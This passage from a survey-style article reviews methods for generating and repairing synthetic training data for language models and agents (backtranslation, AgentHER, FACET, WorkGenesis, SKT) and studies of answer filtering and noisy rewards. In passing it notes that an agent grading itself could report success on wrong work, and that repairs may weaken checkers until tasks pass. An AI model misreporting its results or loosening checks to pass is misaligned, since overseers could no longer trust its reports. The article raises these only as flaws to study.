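Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with text that people had already published on the web and had a model guess which instruction each passage would answer. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take real sentences in one language and have a model supply the sentences they might be translations of. The procedure has four steps:

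1. Fine-tune LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the instruction from the answer.
2. Use this model to write an instruction for each of 502,133 web passages.
3. Fine-tune another copy of LLaMA on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, and have it rate every new pair on a five-point scale.
4. Fine-tune LLaMA on the best new pairs and the original ones, have the improved model rate all the new pairs again, and train the final model on its selection.

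In the last round of ratings, 39% of the new pairs scored at least 4, and 8% (41,821) scored at least 4.5. Adding more selected pairs to the training data improved the model, but adding more unselected pairs did not. GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter version's answers to those of text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons. It preferred the answers of LIMA, a model of the same size trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, to those of text-davinci-003 in 62.7%.

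People wrote these answers, so a tweet about 63 rescued bears would at least come from a page about bears. But web pages contain mistakes too, and the ratings measure general quality without a separate fact check.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InverseCoder*, applied the idea to programs. They took 111,183 pairs that GPT-4 had generated with Evol-Instruct and fine-tuned open code models on them. They then extracted the code from the stored answers and had each fine-tuned model write ten new instructions for every piece of code. The same model judged whether the code correctly answered each instruction. Its score depends on how strongly the model favours YES over NO as the first word of its verdict:

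$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{YES}}}}{e^{z_{\text{YES}}} + e^{z_{\text{NO}}}}$$

Here z is the raw value the model gives each word before converting the values to probabilities. If z is 2 for YES and 0 for NO, the score is 0.88. Pairing each piece of code with its highest-scoring instruction gave 90,363 new pairs.

The method relies on models being better at describing code than at writing it. To test this, Wu, Huang and colleagues had two models describe the correct programs in MBPP+. They then had GPT-4 write a program from each description and checked it with the benchmark's tests.

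| What the model did | CodeLlama-based model | DeepSeek-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote code from the task | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Described the code, and GPT-4 rewrote it | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Described the code, and people rewrote it (30 problems) | 86.7% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 programs better than either model and may have filled gaps in the descriptions, so the second row somewhat overstates the descriptions' quality. The results from people show the same pattern but cover few problems.

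The experiment also used only correct programs, while some of the Evol-Instruct code is presumably wrong, and InverseCoder never runs it. A model describing `common` may well turn the call to `sorted` into "return the shared elements in ascending order", which recreates the original fault. The method also keeps the best of ten descriptions without requiring a minimum score, so it keeps one even if all ten are bad.

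Training on the new pairs as well as the old ones raised the scores of three models by 3.1 to 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 0.8 to 1.5 points on MBPP+. This is a real gain from a model's own output, but it doesn't cleanly test repair, because the original pairs stay in the data with their faults and the new pairs make the data set 81% larger.

### Giving a failed run a new goal

An agent is a model that works in steps, for example by opening web pages or calling other programs. Agents often fail, and developers usually train only on the successful runs. Hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique from 2017, uses failed attempts too. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the program stores the attempt as a successful example of pushing the block to that place.

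Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, does the same with goals written in ordinary language. A new goal is valid if it meets two conditions:

- What the agent saw during the run supports every factual claim in the goal.
- Two judges each have a confidence of at least θ that the run achieves the goal. The best value of θ in Ding's tests was 0.5.

The process first drops runs that yield no usable information or contain serious errors, such as made-up observations. GPT-4o mini then reads a summary of what the agent achieved and proposes a new goal. It is instructed to write a natural request of about the same complexity that the run fully satisfies, without referring to the old goal. GPT-4o mini also rates its own proposal, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checks it against the full run. The process allows up to three attempts.

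The two judges are less independent than the definition suggests, because one wrote the goal and was given only a summary. The published algorithm also has a loophole that, if every attempt fails, lets it accept a goal that GPT-4o mini rated between 0.4 and 0.5 and that was never given to Qwen.

One of Ding's own examples shows how the method can go wrong. The user wants a list of their open issues (reported problems) in a software project that nobody has updated in the last 30 days, with labels. The agent takes three steps:

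1. It opens a list of 11 open issues with their labels and dates.
2. It filters for issues updated in the last 30 days and gets 8.
3. It reports that there are 8 open issues, all recent, and none that match the request.

The answer is wrong because 11 − 8 = 3 issues must be older. The agent kept the recent issues instead of the older ones. *AgentHER* still describes this as a case where nothing matched, and the new goal is to list all open issues assigned to the user with their labels and dates. The judges accepted this goal with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91 because the run had returned 11 issues with those details.

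The page in step 1 contains everything the new goal asks for, but the agent's report mentions only 8 issues and lists no labels or dates. A model trained on this pair learns to apply a filter nobody requested and to leave out three issues. Keeping the original goal and correcting the answer would have been better.

To measure such errors, Ding had three doctoral students judge whether each run correctly and completely demonstrated its new goal. The runs came from WebArena, where agents use copies of websites such as shops and forums, and ToolBench, where they call online services.

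| Goals | Valid on WebArena | Valid on ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with GPT-4o mini as the only judge | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Accepted with both judges | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Rejected | 38.7% | 35.8% |

With the second judge, the error rate on WebArena fell from 5.9% to 2.9%. But the 2.9% comes from only 4 errors in 137 pairs, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 7%, and the drop could be due to chance. The filter also rejected many usable goals.

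For the main test, Ding trained models on WebArena runs and measured how many of 200 other WebArena tasks they completed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which completed 8.2% before training.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Failed runs with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random goals | 20.4% |
| AgentHER with matching goals | 26.5% |

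Training with matching goals scored 6.1 points higher than training with random ones, which is good evidence that the new goals usually fit the runs. However, random goals gave 2.6 of the 8.7 points that AgentHER gained over training on successful runs alone, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on more runs. Across four models, AgentHER gained 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench. Writing and checking the new goals for 3,000 runs cost $2.98.

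The gains shrank quickly when Ding repeated the process with failures from the newly trained model. Two more rounds raised the score only to 28.2%, and the share of runs that received an acceptable goal fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

### Finding the part at fault

An agent task now often has four parts: an instruction, an environment (the files and programs on the machine), a reference solution, and a checker that tests the machine's final state. A new instruction won't help if the environment lacks a library or the checker looks for the wrong file.

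Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, generate tasks of this kind for agents that type commands in a terminal. A task has to pass four checks. If e₀ is the state of the machine at the start and e_T its state after the reference solution has run, the rule is

$$\text{accept} = B \;\wedge\; \neg V(e_0) \;\wedge\; (e_T \neq \bot) \;\wedge\; V(e_T)$$

B is true if the environment builds and starts, V(e) is true if the checker passes in state e, and ⊥ means the solution failed to run. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

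Suppose the task is to combine two customer lists into a file called `merged.csv`, without duplicates. Each of these invented faults would fail a different check.

| Check | Fault |
|---|---|
| The environment builds | The setup installs a library that doesn't exist |
| The checker fails at the start | The checker tests only whether the two original lists exist |
| The solution runs | The solution reads a column called "email", but the file calls it "e-mail" |
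| The checker then passes | The solution writes `merged.csv`, but the checker looks for `output.csv` |

After a failure, a routing step reads the log and assigns the fault to one part of the task. It assigns errors in building or starting the machine to the environment, crashes of the solution to the solution, and faulty tests to the checker. If the instruction doesn't match the machine, either one may be at fault. A model then repairs only the part assigned the fault, and all four checks run again on a clean machine. The process allows up to five repairs before it discards the task.

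The weak point is that the acceptance rule doesn't include the instruction. In the last example, the right repair is to make the checker look for `merged.csv`. If the routing step attributes the failure to the solution instead, the model may change the solution to write `output.csv`. All four checks then pass, but any agent that follows the instruction fails.

FACET reduces this risk by building the environment first and writing the other parts from what is on the machine. A model also compares plans for the instruction and the solution before the final versions exist. The four checks can't catch a mismatch that a later repair introduces.

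Of the 7,446 tasks that reached the checks, 2,856 (38%) passed on the first try. Repair saved 3,222 (70%) of the other 4,590, and the rest were discarded. The final data set has 6,078 tasks, more than twice as many as it would have had without repair.

The order in which a model writes the parts also matters. Shi and colleagues tried three orders with the same 100 starting points.

| Order | Reached the checks | Passed at once | Passed after repair |
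|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, solution, checker | 99 | 46 | 83 |
| Instruction, checker, solution | 91 | 22 | 63 |
| All three together | 96 | 36 | 65 |

The totals after repair aren't directly comparable, because the first order had five rounds of repair and the others had three. But the difference before repair is strong evidence for writing the solution before the checker. Of the 88 starting points that reached the checks in all three orders, 29 passed without repair only when the solution came first, and 9 only when the checker came first. The advantage of writing the solution first over writing everything together could be due to chance.

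In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) also write the solution before the instruction, much as in backtranslation. They lengthen the solution of an existing task, adapt the environment, and then rewrite the checker and the instruction to match. In a small experiment, 65.9% of tasks written this way passed validation, compared with 41.8% when the instruction came first.

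They also add a condition that FACET's rule lacks. The instruction must state everything the checker requires, unless the agent can work it out from the files. This would rule out the task with the wrong file name, but testing this condition requires comparing the instruction with the checker, not just running the solution.

### Repairing rubrics and skill-based tasks

No simple program can decide whether a budget report is good. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, generate office tasks of this kind from real documents on the web, along with a rubric that lists what a good result must contain. A rubric has 42 items on average. An agent does the work, an LLM judge scores the result, and a model assigns each unmet item to one or more of three causes:

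- **Agent:** the requirement is reasonable, but the agent didn't meet it.
- **Rubric:** the item is too strict, misreads the request or conflicts with the files.
- **Task:** the request contradicts itself or refers to something that the files don't contain.

For example, the agent might add up a column wrongly, the rubric might require figures for 2025 when the spreadsheet ends in 2024, or the request might mention a contract that isn't attached. WorkGenesis doesn't correct the agent's mistakes, but it repairs the other two faults by changing the request, the rubric or the files it generated. It never changes the real documents. The agent then does the work again. If the same item still has a rubric or task fault after three rounds, WorkGenesis discards the task and starts again.

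The first versions averaged 1.66 items with a rubric fault and 0.92 with a task fault, and both numbers fell to zero after three rounds. WorkGenesis accepts a task only when the model finds no such faults, so the zeros aren't independent evidence of quality. GLM-5.2 also runs every stage, so it may miss the same fault when writing the rubric and when reviewing it. The review covers only unmet items, so if the rubric contains a wrong total and the agent makes the same mistake, the item gets full marks and isn't reviewed.

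Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, generate tasks that call for particular agent skills, which are published packages of instructions and tools. Each task must pass three stages of checks in order:

1. A program checks that the task is complete, that the reference solution earns full marks in a clean workspace, and that the task doesn't copy out answers or the rules in the skill.
2. A model checks that the instruction is clear, that the agent has all the information it needs, and that nothing gives away the answer in other words. An agent then tries the task with and without the skills, and has to score higher with them.
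3. Another agent tries the task five times. If it earns full marks three or more times, the task is too easy.

A task that fails goes back for repair with a description of the problem, then starts again from stage 1. This is sensible because a change that makes a task harder can also make it impossible.

The comparison with and without the skills is a weak test because it uses only one attempt of each kind. If the skills make no difference and an agent is equally likely to earn full marks or nothing, it will still score higher with the skills 25% of the time.

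The three systems differ in what they can change and in how much they report about discarded tasks.

| System | What it can repair | Limit | Tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Instruction, environment, solution or checker | Five repairs | 6,078 of 7,446 |
| WorkGenesis | Request, rubric or generated files | Three rounds for the same item | 20,000, with no discard rate |
| SKT | The whole task package | A fixed number, not stated | 4,000, with no discard rate |

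Tan and colleagues report a yield for a later stage of SKT, in which they paired its 4,000 tasks with each of eight combinations of model and agent software. Of the 32,000 pairings, 27,164 (85%) produced a usable run. They also trained a model on similar data made without checks or repair, and its scores fell on all four benchmarks. That comparison removes the checks and the repairs together, so it doesn't show how much repair contributes.

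### Writing the task from a real machine

Letting the model see the computer before it writes tasks prevents some infeasible ones, so there is less to repair. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* for agents that operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. They start a virtual computer and load it with real content, such as spreadsheets from Excel forums or presentations from a research archive.

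Kimi-K2.5, a model that can read images, receives a screenshot and the list of files and programs in the setup. It writes a goal and five yes-or-no questions about what the goal requires. The same model, with a different prompt, then answers each question. If every answer is yes, the agent attempts the task. Otherwise, the model receives the answers and writes another goal.

In the paper's example, the goal is to open a quarterly report and add a chart of the revenue column. The three questions are whether the file `Q3.xlsx` is on the desktop, the spreadsheet program is installed, and the screen is unlocked. None is about whether the report has a revenue column. If the report contains only costs, the task is impossible even though all three answers are yes.

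The check therefore depends on the model identifying every requirement that matters. The model also has to answer from the screenshot and the setup list, which may not show a workbook's other sheets. A program that opened the file and looked for the column would be more reliable.

Jung and colleagues collected 93,000 runs this way. Training on them raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent from 26.3% to 45.0% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Training on human recordings from an earlier data set lowered the rate to between 8% and 10%. The new data is clearly useful, but only part of it went through the check, and there is no comparison between the checked and unchecked parts. The agent also judges its own success, so it could chart the wrong column and still report that it had succeeded.

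### How a repair can go wrong

Repair changes the standard that an answer has to meet, so it can make a pair consistent without making it worth learning from.

Changing an instruction from counting separate occurrences of a substring to counting overlapping ones turns a wrong program into a good answer to a reasonable task. Other repairs make a mistake part of the task. An instruction that fits `common` exactly would tell the solver to sort the elements and then discard the order. The instruction and program would match, but a model trained on them would still learn to write a pointless step.

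AgentHER addresses this by dropping runs with serious errors and giving less weight to those with smaller ones. Without this step, the share of invalid goals rose from 2.9% to 4.3%, and the trained model completed 25.0% of the WebArena tasks instead of 26.5%. FACET gives the model the original specification when it repairs an environment, so that the model doesn't just delete a requirement that is hard to set up. WorkGenesis protects the real documents but can still relax a rubric item until the agent meets it. Neither paper measures how often repairs weaken a task.

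An instruction written after the answer can also **reveal the solution**. One instruction in InverseCoder's illustration includes a requirement to use `while`, which reveals how the stored program works. Choosing the description that the model most confidently matches to the code may favour such details. AgentHER has a similar weakness, because a goal such as "Find the Italian restaurant rated 4.6" could meet both of its conditions while revealing part of what the agent was supposed to find.

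SKT uses a program to find copied text and a model to find paraphrases, but Tan and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed these checks. Li, Shi and colleagues audited their instructions after 15 rounds of rewriting and found that none contained literal leaks and only 0.1% referred to the hidden tests. Such an audit would probably miss a reworded hint.

Dropping a requirement is often the easiest way to make a pair agree, but it can make the task trivial. The new goal for the GitLab run drops the 30-day limit. Another of Ding's examples starts with a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has a vegan menu and is open after 9 pm on Sundays. The new goal keeps the vegan menu but drops the star and the late opening. Ding prompts the model for goals of similar complexity but doesn't measure whether the new ones are easier.

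SKT tests difficulty directly, but luck affects the result here too. A task that the agent can solve 80% of the time has a 6% chance of passing as difficult. Shi and colleagues compared FACET with two other procedures, using the same 500 starting points and the same model to attempt the accepted tasks.

| Procedure | Tasks accepted | Solved on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified version of FACET | 78 | 80.8% |
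| Procedure based on TerminalWorld, an earlier system | 139 | 58.8% |
| FACET | 350 | 25.1% |

Repair saved 168 of FACET's 350 tasks, and the low success rate suggests that it didn't fill the data set with easy ones. But the rate could also be low because the checker is unfair. FACET's tasks have 23 tests on average, and 54% of the failed runs in the full data set missed only one or two. Some of those tests may enforce details that the instruction never mentions.

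Checkers can also be too lenient. Shi and colleagues ran incomplete solutions on 95 tasks whose parts a model had written together, and nine passed. They ran this test on only 7 of the 99 tasks written in FACET's usual order, so FACET's own rate is unknown. In the last round of tasks from Li, Shi and colleagues, the median task had tests for only 57% of the requirements in its instruction.

Finally, a repaired instruction may **describe something nobody would ask for**. AgentHER's prompt specifies a natural request, but Ding's annotators judged only whether the run fulfilled it. The new goals are more varied, covering 14 of 18 kinds of task compared with 11 for the successful runs, but that doesn't show that people would ask for them.

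Basing tasks on real material probably helps more. ProCUA-SFT uses real files and shows the model an example instruction from an earlier data set as a guide to style. WorkGenesis combines real documents with a database of what people do in 65 occupations. Training on its tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate from 13.4% to 25.2% on APEX-Agents, a benchmark written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. This suggests the tasks resemble real work, although the model also learned from runs by GLM-5.2, a much larger model that scores 29.7%.

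## What checking the answers does to the trained model's scores

The most direct way to measure how much a check helps is to train the same model separately on answers that pass it, answers that fail it, and a random mixture. In such experiments, checking clearly helped in one study of short programs and barely helped in another, and it often made the trained model worse with long reasoning traces.

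### Experiments with short programs

Wei and colleagues used SelfCodeAlign to build several sets of 15,600 pairs and fine-tuned CodeQwen1.5-7B on each. They counted an answer as failing if it failed any of its tests. Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four selections of 500,000 pairs from OpenCodeInstruct, and counted an answer as failing only if it failed all ten of its tests.

| Answers used for training | SelfCodeAlign: HumanEval+ | OpenCodeInstruct: HumanEval | OpenCodeInstruct: HumanEval+ |
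|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 57.9 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Random | 61.6 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| Passing | 65.2 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| Top marks from an LLM judge | – | 84.8 | 80.5 |

Each step in the SelfCodeAlign column corresponds to six of HumanEval+'s 164 problems. Training on all 27,700 randomly chosen answers also gave 61.6, so 12,100 more unchecked pairs did not raise the score. In OpenCodeInstruct, choosing passing answers instead of random ones gained only 0.2 points on HumanEval and 0.6 on HumanEval+, which is about one problem.

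Ahmad and colleagues attribute their small gain to lost variety. OpenCodeInstruct has one answer per task, so removing a failing answer also removes the task, and sometimes a correct answer fails because the tests are wrong. In SelfCodeAlign, a task can stay in the data even if some of its answers fail.

This is probably part of the reason, but SelfCodeAlign also lost 44% of its tasks because no answer passed. A simpler difference is that only 24% of the random answers in SelfCodeAlign passed, while those in OpenCodeInstruct passed 72.4% of their tests on average, so a filter had less to remove from OpenCodeInstruct. The OpenCodeInstruct score on HumanEval+ was 3.1 points higher with answers that all pass than with answers that all fail. If the score rose in proportion to the pass rate, going from 72.4% to 100% would add 0.9 points, close to the 0.6 that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

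The LLM judge did better than the tests, even though the answers it gave top marks passed 77.4% of their tests, hardly more than random answers did. It may have done better by picking out clearer tasks or more careful programs. It was also lenient, giving answers that failed every test an average of 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for answers that passed every test.

Wei and colleagues also compared checking answers with using a stronger teacher. They had GPT-4o answer the instructions in their full data set of 74,000 pairs and used its answers unchecked. CodeQwen scored 65.9 on HumanEval+ after training on these answers and 67.1 after training on its own checked answers. Checked answers from a small model can therefore be as useful for training as unchecked answers from a much stronger one. But the check may not explain the whole result, because models sometimes learn better from text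 like their own. StarCoder2-3B, for example, scored 35.4 after training on its own SelfCodeAlign data and 34.1 after training on data from the slightly stronger Llama-3-8B.

### What a failing answer can teach

CodeQwen1.5-7B scored 45.7 on HumanEval+ before any of this training. Training on failing answers alone raised the score by 12.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the 19.5-point gain from training on passing ones.

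Some of that benefit probably comes from learning the format. CodeQwen1.5-7B had no instruction tuning, and even a wrong program can teach it to read a request, write one complete function and stop. GPT-3 seems to have learned much the same from Self-Instruct's faulty data.

A failing program also usually contains some correct code. The buggy `common` function returns `list(set(sorted(...)))`, and a correct version could return `sorted(set(...))` with the same expression inside. Training on the buggy version makes the model more likely to take the correct steps of looping over the first list, testing for membership in the second and removing repeats.

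Finally, some correct answers fail because their tests are faulty. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 40% are right, and that 55% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones pass. Then 220 right answers and 30 wrong ones pass, a pass rate of 25%, similar to SelfCodeAlign's. The 750 failing answers include 180 right ones, so 24% of the "failing" data is correct. These percentages are hypothetical, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their generated tests may be wrong. Faulty tests would make the difference in scores between training on passing and failing answers smaller than the difference between training on right and wrong ones.

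### Experiments with long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and developers often train smaller models on these traces. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 736,712 Python solutions with traces to 28,904 programming-contest questions. The questions for 445,618 of these solutions came with tests, so the researchers could separate the solutions that passed from those that failed. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections of these solutions.

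| Answers used for training | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passing | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failing every test | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on failing answers beat the one trained on passing answers by 5.3 points. Faulty tests are a less likely explanation here than in OpenCodeInstruct, because the tests came with the contest problems or were derived from their known solutions. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain the low score for passing answers, since the failing set was just as small and the model trained on it scored only 1.8 points below the one trained on the full set.

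However, the failing answers were to harder questions than the passing ones. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong answer to a hard question can be more useful for training than a right answer to an easy one. It doesn't show that wrong answers are better in themselves, because it didn't compare right and wrong answers to the same questions.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested filters as part of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data. They applied each filter to 63,200 DeepSeek-R1 answers, sampled 31,600 of those that remained, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the sample. For comparison, they used a random half of the 63,200 answers, so the amount of data was equal. These are some of the results for answers to mathematics questions, averaged over the benchmarks in each subject.

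| Answers used for training | Mathematics | Science | Code | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 46.4 | 15.2 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 46.7 | 14.9 | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 46.7 | 14.8 | 41.1 |
| Answers that a GPT model verified | 61.4 | 48.3 | 13.1 | 40.0 |

Training on verified answers gave a mathematics score 3.4 points lower than training on a random half of the answers. The standard error of each mathematics score is about 1 point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. For science questions, the best filter kept the longest answers. For code, the best filter was a simple text classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. No filter in any subject did clearly better than using all the answers, so Guha and colleagues did not filter answers for their final data set.

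Guha and colleagues also tried filtering with generated unit tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test for each Python answer in a pool of 45,000 pairs, and they trained one model on 16,000 pairs that passed and another on 16,000 random pairs. The model trained on filtered data scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5 for the other, and also did worse on two other contest benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at programming than DeepSeek-R1, so some of its tests may have rejected good solutions to hard questions.

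Verification did help a larger model when Guha and colleagues compared versions of an earlier data set of 114,000 examples with and without it. With verification, the average score fell from 45.0 to 41.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model but rose from 62.1 to 64.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment didn't test why, but the smaller model may have been still learning to reason at length, for which flawed traces are good enough, while the larger one could already do this and gained more from correct content.

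How the answers were checked affected scores even more than whether they were checked. Filtering the same data set with Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions, left 83,000 examples, while filtering it with an LLM judge left 114,000. On the AIME 2025 competition, the model trained on the Math-Verify set scored 22.7 and the one trained on the judge's set scored 44.0. The judge presumably recognised more right answers in unusual notation. Benchmark grading had a similar problem, since the model that scored 44.0 when one program read its answers scored only 31.3 when another did.

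### Teachers, traces and hard questions

For easier questions, these results may be explained by a strong teacher making few mistakes, which leaves little for a filter to remove. But only 34% of the OpenCodeReasoning solutions passed their tests. The teacher's accuracy also seems to be a poor guide to how useful its answers are. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of the benchmarks. Switching the mathematics teacher to QwQ-32B raised the trained model's average mathematics score from 64.8 to 71.6, a larger gain than any answer filter gave.

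The length of the traces is a more convincing explanation. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a trace with a wrong final answer is a mixture of right and wrong steps, many of which a model can reuse. If a trace has 50 steps and each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that the whole trace is right is only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Discarding every trace with a mistake would therefore throw away mostly good reasoning, whereas a wrong one-word answer from Self-Instruct has no good steps to save.

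*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained on 4,600 traces that all ended in a wrong answer averaged 63.1% across its benchmarks, only 3.2 points below a model trained on as many traces with right answers. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the traces lowered scores by only 4.3 points. Shortening the traces does far more damage. When Guha and colleagues removed the parts where the model reconsiders its work, the average trace shrank from 11,600 tokens to 300 and scores fell by 49.1% in relative terms. Removing 97% of the text takes out much more than reconsideration, but the drop confirms that the reasoning in a trace matters and not just the final answer.

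Trace length can explain why wrong answers do little harm, but not why removing them makes a model worse. For the model to get worse, filtering must also remove something valuable. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, attributes a similar drop to the answers becoming less varied, though its filters selected by length and difficulty, not correctness.

Hard questions generally seem to matter more than variety. More variety did not help by itself in OpenThoughts, where combining 16 sources of code questions gave a lower average (36.4) than using only the best two (41.3). Keeping the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest raised the code results by about 6% compared with choosing questions at random. A correctness filter selects in the opposite direction, because it mostly removes hard questions.

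This also fits SelfCodeAlign's better results on HumanEval+, which is much easier than LiveCodeBench, so a model can lose many of its hard training tasks without scoring lower on it. Checking can also help with long traces, since it improved X-Coder's results on LiveCodeBench. A filter like X-Coder's, which picks the best of several answers to the same hard question, avoids most of the loss of hard tasks.

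### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a wrong stored answer does harm at every attempt, just as a faulty test does. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training compares their rewards. If r_k is the reward for attempt k, r̄ is the average reward and s is the standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

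$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the earlier question about a car's average speed, the right answer is 40 km/h and the tempting mistake is 45. Suppose the stored answer is 45, and a model gets 40 in six attempts out of eight and 45 in the other two. The two wrong attempts get a reward of 1, so r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each right one about −0.58, so training would make the model less likely to give the right answer, even though it usually gives it now.

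If the stored answer were 7,000 instead, no attempt would match it, so every attempt would get the same reward of 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such wrong answers "inactive" and wrong answers that the model sometimes produces "active". They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong answers, using the model's own mistakes as the active ones. The table shows the average score over six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

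| Share of wrong stored answers | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 10% wrong answers, active errors lowered the score by 6.3 points more than inactive errors did. At 90%, active errors left the model worse than before training, while the model trained with inactive errors still gained 11.4 points from the remaining 80 right answers. Generated data probably contains many active errors, because a language model wrote the answers and another language model is likely to make similar mistakes.

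Yang, Zhu and colleagues also tried correcting the stored answers during training. Their method replaces a stored answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has usually been the most common and is becoming more frequent. With 50% active errors, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9. The method depends on the model tending towards right answers as it learns. In the car problem, if the model increasingly answered 45, the method would replace a correct 40 with it.

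*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that a model trained by reinforcement learning on only wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This suggested that wrong answers hardly matter. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed such cases, which made up 16.4% of the data, using a program for comparing expressions, an LLM judge and GPT-5 Pro. This left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

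Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems gave 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on clean data, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on other competition problems. It was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. This suggests that most of the model's gain from wrong answers came from learning the format. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and was 1.5% lower when a tenth were wrong. Five modified versions of GRPO, some designed to handle noise, didn't close the gap when half the answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang did not test the correction method from Yang, Zhu and colleagues.

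The problem did not show in the reward during training. The reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on clean data, because the wrong answers were the base model's own mistakes and the model could easily repeat them.

Zhu and Kang also studied ordinary human errors. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that had faults. Five models trained on the original version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected version. This is unusually good evidence for repair, because both versions contain the same 600 tasks and the test set had corrected answers too. Most of the filtering experiments provide weaker evidence, because they change the choice of tasks along with the answers.

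### How bad can a check be?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a fallible check makes reinforcement learning go backwards. As before, let a be the share of right answers that pass and b the share of wrong answers that pass. If w is the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly, their simplified model of GRPO gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

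Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is larger than b, w falls towards zero, and a poor check slows learning but doesn't change the final result, which is the point of the paper's title. If b is larger, w rises towards one, and if they are equal, the model drifts without improving. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts.

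A filter for instruction data needs a high a/b, because it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by that ratio. Suppose a strict set of tests passes 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a lenient set passes 90% and 30%. The strict tests multiply the odds by 6 and the lenient ones by 3, so the strict tests give cleaner training data, but less of it. For reinforcement learning, the relevant quantity is a − b, which is 0.25 for the strict tests and 0.6 for the lenient ones. A model that is wrong half the time would learn nearly twice as fast with the lenient tests, even after allowing for the different values of σ.

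The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang's results, but the two involve different kinds of error. Random errors affect different attempts each time and average out as long as a is larger than b, whereas a wrong stored answer misgrades the same problem in the same way every time. For the car problem with 45 as the stored answer, a is 0 and b is above 0, so a − b is negative for that problem, however accurate the rest of the data set is. The same is true of a faulty test that fails every correct program.

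Better checks should therefore help more in reinforcement learning than in a single round of fine-tuning. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates tests for 26,600 contest problems, reports that test quality is very important for both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Training on a model's own data again and again

If each model generates the training data for the next without new information, the text can lose rare patterns and gain errors with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse. Feng and colleagues argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) that a verifier can prevent it by selecting which generated examples to keep.

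A simple calculation shows why the verifier has to be good enough. Suppose a model's answers have odds o of being right, and a check multiplies these odds by a/b. The next model learns imperfectly from the accepted answers, so its own odds are the data's odds times c, where c is below 1. Each round then gives

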